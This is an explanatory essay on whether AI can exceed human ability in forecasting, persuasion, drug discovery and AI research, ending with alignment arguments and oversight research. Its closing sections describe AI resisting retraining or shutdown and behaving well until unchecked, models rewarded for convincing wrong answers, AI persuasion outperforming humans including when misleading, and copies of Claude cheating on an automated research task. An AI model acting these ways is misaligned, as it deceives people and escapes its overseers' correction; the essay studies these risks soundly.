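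The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from today's AI systems, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. It admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in late 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although research shows that teams do better. Working alone matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

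Some AI systems may also rely on human forecasts. ForecastBench gives systems the current market price for some questions, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* compares 527 ForecastBench entrants with a forecaster who copies the price. Of these, 442 did worse than the copier and none demonstrably did better. A system that copies well could tie with experts without any judgement of its own.

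Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest. It gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, takes a combined forecast from each, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. One question in spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_professionals),

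where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the professionals did better.

The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025. A score of −20 means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score as −0.26. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

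Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. One came third in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

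De Neufville now thinks hard-to-explain human judgement matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of research that would take too long. An AI system can do that research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. These are real examples of the local documents that lowered the expected score from 0.21 to 0.17 above. They suggest that some seemingly irreducible human error comes from a lack of time.

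### Will AI stop at the level of the best forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is still correct in December 2026, because AI has matched the best human forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. But the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year, and it is too early to tell whether they will stop at that level.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer by about July 2028. He suggests that if AI stops improving at the level of the best human forecasters, the human level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. That inference goes too far, because a plateau might only mean that forecasting leaves little room to improve on the best humans, and we could conclude little from that about a task such as proving theorems.

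Other evidence suggests that the best forecasters still have room to improve. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 races with prices on the prediction market Polymarket the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won a close race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Sixteen races are too few to prove much, and the company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that even real-money market prices can fail to reflect useful information.

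Experts also make errors that all go in the same direction, which are avoidable in principle. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at only 5 per cent. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election, but they expected it to improve gradually.

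A clear win for AI would need a larger contest. One with several hundred new geopolitical questions, and human teams that discuss and update their forecasts, could reveal a moderate advantage that 99 questions would miss. People will probably use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor allow people only "simple automated tools". If people need a leading AI system to keep up with AI, a more useful test would be whether the person adds anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a person can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves.

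An AI that is only as accurate as human forecasters still has a large practical advantage, because it is faster and cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast about the common cold, which took five minutes and used 212 sources. It gave a 7 per cent chance that colds would halve by 2040, while a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. One company founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If so, the profit may come less from better judgement than from searching hundreds of markets every week for mistaken prices.

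### Changing people's opinions

AI has made clearer progress beyond the human level in persuasion, at least when success means changing what people say they believe. Early results suggested a plateau. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages about ten American political issues. They showed the messages to some of their 25,982 participants and compared people's opinions afterwards. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the difference seemed to come from whether a model could write a coherent message on the right subject, which the larger models already did almost every time.

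This apparently low ceiling applies to a single short message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations about 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than static messages from the same models, so much of the earlier plateau came from the single-message format.

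Model size still mattered less than how developers trained and prompted a model. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51 per cent. One method generated several replies and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. Instructions on how to argue increased the effect by up to 27 per cent, and the best instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

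The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims by the models, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models could produce many more relevant claims in a few minutes than a person could, and people rarely had time to check them.

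These experiments measured how persuasive AI was, but the prediction is about how it compares with people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,242 participants, in which people taking an online quiz were paired with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn one for succeeding.

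Quiz takers chose the AI's recommended answer 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, with 45.7 per cent choosing it for the AI and 35.4 per cent for humans. People with no persuader answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly. Misleading advice lowered that score by about 15 percentage points when it came from the AI and by about 8 when it came from a person.

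Schoenegger's human persuaders were ordinary participants, so Narayanan and Kapoor could object that these people had no training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) largely answers this objection. It compared AI with random online workers, the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI changed opinions on social and political issues more than the experts did. It also outdid professional canvassers, including at getting people to donate real money to charity.

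All of these conversations were in writing, where AI can produce facts quickly and a debater can't use voice or presence. An expert who met people face to face might still do better. But in written arguments about politics, the best human persuaders evidently had not reached the ceiling.

### Changing what people do

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, not about changing their opinions, and people give up nothing by changing a survey answer. They criticise an earlier Google DeepMind evaluation because the most it asked of people was to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false, but it dismisses the one about persuasion too quickly.

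Researchers have only recently begun to measure AI's effect on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work had mostly tested people in the United States and Britain on public policy, and had measured only changes in belief. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI made people considerably more likely to take actions such as signing a real petition or giving money to charity.

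However, the effects on opinions and behaviour were not correlated. Supplying information changed people's opinions, but there was no evidence that it changed what they did. The researchers also tried eight strategies designed to change behaviour, and all eight worked better than the strategy that was best at changing opinions. A system's skill at changing opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether it can get people to act, and a plateau in one wouldn't imply a plateau in the other.

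Signing a petition takes a few seconds, and donors may be glad they gave. Persuading somebody to hand over their savings or leak their employer's secrets is much harder, and researchers can't ethically test it. The quiz experiment came a little closer, because people who believed the misleading advice lost money. But they were deceived while trying to act in their own interest, which is different from knowingly accepting a loss. Fraud works the same way, and human fraudsters already take billions of dollars a year, so deception can do much of the harm people fear from persuasion.

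Evidence from real elections gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact has zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Voters who already have strong loyalties and hear from both sides may be hard for any persuader to sway. If both campaigns use excellent AI, much of its effect might cancel out.

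### Long relationships and millions of conversations

Most persuasion experiments consist of a single conversation lasting a few minutes. They can't show how much influence an AI companion or assistant could gain by talking to somebody every day for years and learning what they worry about and whom they trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, describes a small, week-long study of the kind of messaging that romance fraudsters use. Participants trusted an AI agent more than they trusted human operators, and complied with its requests 46 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. The requests were harmless, but romance fraudsters also build trust first, then persuade victims to give up their savings.

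This is the best evidence so far against the persuasion prediction, but it comes from too few people to settle the matter. The prediction about self-interest remains open until someone runs a stronger test. Such a test would compare AI with trained human persuaders over months, with both asking participants for something they were clearly reluctant to give.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also leaves out how many people a machine can reach. A canvasser who has 30 conversations a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 1,300 years to speak to ten million people. An AI system could do it in a day with enough compute. Even if the system were no more persuasive than the canvasser, and only one conversation in 200 changed a vote, it would change 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

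## Drug trials and AI research, where thinking is not the only input

Speed helps a machine a great deal when it can hold millions of conversations at once, but less when it must wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Some sceptics conclude that even a very intelligent machine would achieve little extra, because results also depend on experiments, materials and time.

This argument is much more about how fast AI could pull ahead of people than about how far. A drug that takes ten years to test may still be one that no human chemist would have found. But waiting for test results also limits how far AI gets in a given period, especially if it needs experiments to improve itself.

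### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. The idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit brings when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei rejects both the view that superior intelligence would solve everything within days and the view that it would add very little.

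Amodei lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, chaos, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Chaos can limit how well a task can be done, while slow cells and slow regulators only delay the result. A lack of data can do either. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Thinking harder about the same measurements might not help, but building a bigger accelerator would.

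Suppose a ten-year project consists of two years of thinking and eight years of trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years for the trials, so the project would go only 10/8 = 1.25 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that better thinking leaves the trials unchanged. Suppose the team tests candidates one at a time, and each has a 10 per cent chance of working. On average it will need ten attempts. If better thinking raised the chance to 50 per cent, it would need two, and the trials would take 1.6 years instead of eight. If thinking also took no time, the project would be 10/1.6 = 6.25 times as fast. In this example, choosing better experiments speeds up the project far more than thinking faster between them.

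Amodei believes that biology has a lot of room for such gains. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks people could often have made these discoveries sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since they first had to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria.

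He guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could produce a century's worth in one year, because many experiments have to build on earlier ones. Speeding up the ten-year project above tenfold would mean cutting the trials from eight years to one. A field can also progress faster by running ten times as many projects side by side, without shortening any of them, but then it needs far more laboratories and patients.

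### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this usually takes two and a half to four years, but that it now averages 12 to 18 months and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules for each drug.

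"But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters in July 2026, as Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The later stages have indeed taken much longer:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 months |
| Preparation for human trials and first safety tests | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 12 months |
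| Until the first patients joined Phase 2a | Mid-2022 to June 2023 | 12 months |
| Phase 2a, with 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| Until the first patient in Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
| Phase 3, with 320 patients | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 39 months |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 months |

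The early dates are approximate. The medical publication AJMC counts 30 months from the start of the target search to the end of the first safety tests, while *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account, counts 30 months to "clinical testing".

If the plan holds, the whole process will take 129 months, or nearly 11 years. Even if AI had found the drug instantly, it would still have taken 111 months. Early research usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI saved 12 to 30 months, making the whole process about 9 to 23 per cent faster. That is close to the pessimistic answer of 1.25 times as fast.

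Thinking could not have replaced the trials. In Phase 2a, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, on average, while the 17 who took a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but with so few patients the margins of error overlap, so only trials with more patients can show whether the drug works.

However, much of the delay has little to do with biology. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase 3, which together make up about 15 of the 129 months. Most of Phase 3 will be spent finding patients, as Insilico expects to enrol the last one in November 2028, 26 months after the first. Better organisation could shorten this, as could adding hospitals and clinics to the 50 or so planned.

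A better drug would help even more. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because researchers have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the effect being measured, so if the drug worked twice as well, the trial would need about 80 patients instead of 320. At the planned rate of about 12 a month, enrolment would take less than seven months. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which worked very well, in nine months. But a smaller trial is worse at finding rare side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not appear among 320 patients, let alone 80.

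So whether AI transforms medicine depends mainly on whether the drugs it finds succeed more often or work better. There is very little evidence on this yet. When Insilico published the Phase 2a results in 2025, *AI Meets IPF* noted that no drug from AI-based discovery had successfully completed clinical testing.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Some scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

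Extra ideas can be useful even when they add to a backlog. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will usually do better choosing them from a hundred than from a dozen, as long as somebody can tell which are promising. The survey doesn't show whether the ideas scientists tested were any better than before.

Mathematics has no such delay, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world. This is probably one reason AI progressed so suddenly in mathematics in 2026. AI research lies between mathematics and medicine, because its experiments run on computers but the largest take months and cost a great deal.

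### AI that improves AI

Since Good's essay of 1965, people who expect AI to far surpass humans have mostly expected it to do so by improving itself. Human engineers might build a system somewhat more capable than they are, but the number of engineers is limited, and they don't think faster each year. If AI does the research, each improvement also improves the researchers who work on the next one. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes: more compute, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI systems working together. Self-improvement could speed up all three.

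An AI system can improve its successor by writing better code, designing better chips, or producing proofs and worked solutions for the successor to learn from, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. A group of AI systems might also divide up work more efficiently and spend the resources it saves on further research.

Ord starts from the growth equation introduced earlier, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ. *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how much each gain in capability helps with the next. Suppose *k* = 1 and *A* starts at 1.

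- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *r* = ½, *A* reaches 2.25 after one unit of time and 36 after ten.
- If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. *A* reaches about 2.7 after one unit of time and 22,000 after ten.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. With *r* = 2, *A* reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time, 100 after 0.99, and infinity after 1.

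The value of *r* affects how long AI takes to reach a given level, but not how high it can go. In all these examples, *A* eventually passes any level you choose, because the equation contains no ceiling.

Some recent models derive *r* from economics. They let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers. Two things then hold back progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. And new ideas get harder to find, which the models represent with a number β. The result is

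*r* = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore accelerates towards infinity if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.2, but if β is 0.8, *r* is 0.8. Ord warns that measurements are too rough to predict what will happen when *r* is close to 1. He also points out that this version describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because it could produce billions of artificial researchers who are each no better than a good human researcher.

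### Why explosive growth needs ever shorter cycles

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI system can't help with research until somebody has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least a month, no more than 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* cannot become infinite by any date, however large those amounts are. It can do so only if the cycles shrink towards zero fast enough.

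Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of designing faster computers, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the cycles shrank more slowly, to 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years and so on, their total would grow without limit and speed would never become infinite.

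Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months. Speed doubles after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, then every three months. After four years, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and after five they are 512 times as fast. Speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows sixteenfold every year.

Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quick cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI system capable, so the improvements they allow would soon run out. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the cycles were getting shorter, then become a fast exponential, and finally flatten out.

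### Where self-improvement could stop

The level at which growth flattens depends on which limit AI reaches first. Ord distinguishes several:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game in which it started too far behind, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems.
- Hardware may fall short of that limit. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and any civilisation has only so much energy and matter within reach.
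- Algorithms may also fall short. The best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best possible program for the same computer.
- Training data may lack information that people have never put into words, leaving an otherwise very intelligent system unable to learn some skills.
- Progress may stall earlier, because the AI that begins the process has some weakness that it can't overcome.

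Ord thinks many discussions of self-improvement are mistaken to assume that self-improvement would continue to the first of these limits and produce a perfectly rational or even all-knowing machine. Two intelligence explosions might also end at different levels. If one stalled early, that would not prove there was a ceiling, because a different design might go further. Nobody knows how far above human intelligence any of these limits lies.

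Recent progress has depended more on algorithms than on hardware. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year.

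If algorithms matter most, AI could improve itself a great deal without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, so AI research needs compute much as drug research needs patients.

### How much AI research AI can do

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

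Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that its agents produced more than three days of research output for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't mean that research was going three times as fast. Much of the agents' work was coding, running evaluations and fixing problems, while people decided what needed doing.

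The arithmetic of the drug project applies here too. Suppose agents could instantly do 46 per cent of all AI research, which is more than OpenAI claims. People would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so research would go at most 1/0.54 ≈ 1.85 times as fast, unless the agents also made the remaining work easier. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and the speedup becomes much larger as people's share of the work shrinks. If people had to do only 10 per cent, research could be ten times as fast.

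OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern that needs people to choose its tasks doesn't yet complete the loop Good described.

### Will self-improvement fizzle out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement will carry AI very far very quickly. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that its intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He calls this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and finds that its defenders offer very little.

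Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so they needed far more researchers and money. Thorstad adds that hiring artificial researchers wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

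Genewein and colleagues agree that AI research probably gets harder, but question whether this will slow it down soon. Research effort had to grow by an average of about 7 per cent a year to offset an 18-fold fall in productivity over 43 years. A company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it could run that many in about 15 months without taking any computers away. In Ord's equation, Thorstad is right that β is above zero, but growth slows only if β is larger than λ.

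However, more artificial researchers would also need more experiments, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is strongest here. He notes that if nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instant and the rest stay the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. A shortage of compute for experiments could be such a bottleneck. AI might partly make up for the shortage by choosing experiments better, as in drug research, but nobody knows how much this would help.

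Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in ability, as with Elo ratings in chess and Go. Ord answers that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady gain of about 47 points a year, as chess programs made, is also exponential growth in those odds of about 31 per cent a year. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from games more than his evidence from weather forecasting, where an extra day of useful forecast is a more natural unit.

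Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay. He wrote that science already improves itself, because scientists use its discoveries to make further discoveries. But he thought progress was roughly linear even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially, and that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. The results of 2026 have made his claim about mathematics out of date. They don't refute his broader point that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, because mathematics has fewer bottlenecks than almost any other field.

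Self-improvement could also fail because nobody can grade the results well enough. Genewein and colleagues warn that the process might stall, or make AI worse, if tests of general ability don't improve as fast as the systems they measure. AI systems would have to do much of the grading, and a system biased towards its own output, as recent models are, could rate a worse successor as better and choose it. The problem is smaller when a computer can measure the result, such as how fast code runs, so AI might become far cheaper and quicker before it becomes much wiser.

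Self-improvement could be very fast even if it never explodes. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but doesn't otherwise change the shape of progress. Each year would then bring a decade of advances, and people would have a tenth of the time to find out what was wrong with one system before the next arrived. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

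## How the premise supports the case for alignment

Rapid progress in AI would be less worrying if people could always find and fix a system's faults after releasing it. Many researchers doubt that they could, mainly because the system may be far more capable than the people trying to fix it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems far more capable than people are possible.
2. People are likely to build them.
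3. The systems' goals may differ from ours.
4. People could not reliably correct such systems once they were running.
5. People must therefore solve alignment before they build them.

The premise about capability mainly supports the claim about correction. Companies often release faulty products and repair them later, so anyone making the argument has to explain why that would not work for AI.

### How large a gap each version needs

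Good's 1965 essay contained the argument in a single condition, that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Because Good's machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, this version of the argument depends on AI being able to far exceed human ability in every kind of mental work.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. Russell asks whether people could stay in control of their own future after building machines substantially more intelligent than themselves. The machines wouldn't have to be better at everything, but they would need enough of an advantage to win a conflict of interests. The analogy leaves out that developers can shape and test a machine,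 whereas gorillas never designed people or chose what people would want. But people who clear forests for farms or mines harm gorillas without meaning to, which suggests that a more capable species can be dangerous without being hostile.

Richard Ngo turned the gorilla problem into an explicit argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). The argument is that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals will conflict with ours, and the systems will end up controlling humanity's future. It requires goals as well as intelligence, because a system that answers questions brilliantly but pursues no goals would not compete with anyone. Ngo also counts the advantages of being able to copy AI systems, so a large population of them could satisfy the premise even if none were much smarter than a person.

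Joseph Carlsmith needed less in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In this version, AI only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion, while also being able to make plans and understand its own situation. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

- Such systems become possible and affordable (65 per cent).
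- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
- Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 per cent).
- This continues until humanity has permanently lost control (40 per cent).
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

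Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. If we were certain that such systems would become possible and affordable, the product would rise only to about 8 per cent. Most of Carlsmith's doubt was about what the systems would do and whether people could stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the largest gap between human and machine intelligence and reach the most extreme conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about machines much better than any person at almost every kind of prediction and planning. They argue that developers can't directly choose the goals of the systems they train, so a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue goals that differ from people's and would achieve them. Their confidence rests partly on the size of the gap,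 because a machine only slightly better than the best human strategists might lose, and people could then learn from its attempt.

### Why a capability gap weakens oversight

Developers shape current models largely by rewarding answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted, or even whether it was safe to run, so training would reward code that looked right. If raters approved 90 per cent of a model's correct answers but 95 per cent of wrong answers written to sound convincing, the model would get more reward for the convincing wrong answers.

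A more capable system can also make more dangerous mistakes. An incompetent chemist may cause an explosion, but other chemists will understand what happened. An AI system far better at biology than any person could create a hazard that no human expert would recognise or know how to treat.

A capable system might also resist correction. If it is pursuing a goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either could stop it from achieving that goal. This is true even if it doesn't fear death or want power for its own sake. People would probably notice a less capable system resisting them, but a much more capable one might anticipate their checks and behave well until it no longer had to. This is the main reason for wanting to solve alignment before building such a system.

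People can sometimes check work that they can't follow. For example, the proof checker Lean can confirm a formal mathematical proof that hardly anyone understands. But no program can check a business strategy or a research plan this way, so researchers have been looking for other ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

### Weak models as teachers

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so Burns and colleagues, who were at OpenAI, had small models supervise large ones. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some errors. They then trained a large model on these imperfect labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

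(student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 per cent and the model trained on correct answers 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has already learned a lot in pretraining, so the teacher may only need to show it which task to do.

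On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced its own answers over the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 per cent when teacher and student were closer in ability. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size also helped on these puzzles. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

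The real problem may be harder than the experiment. The student models were trained on human writing that showed how to do these tasks well, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what their human supervisors would say, so they may learn to repeat the supervisors' mistakes. And if people can't do the task, they won't have the correct answers needed to calculate the score.

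Newer methods recover much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. The students did almost as well as students trained on correct answers, and each could then teach a larger one.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, using two small open models as teacher and student. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days. Claude recovered 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on programming, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

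Some of the copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to always choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but warned that people may not always be able to follow what automated researchers have done.

### Debate between models

AI systems could also help people supervise by criticising each other's answers. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. A judge who would not have found a flaw alone may recognise it when one of the debaters points it out.

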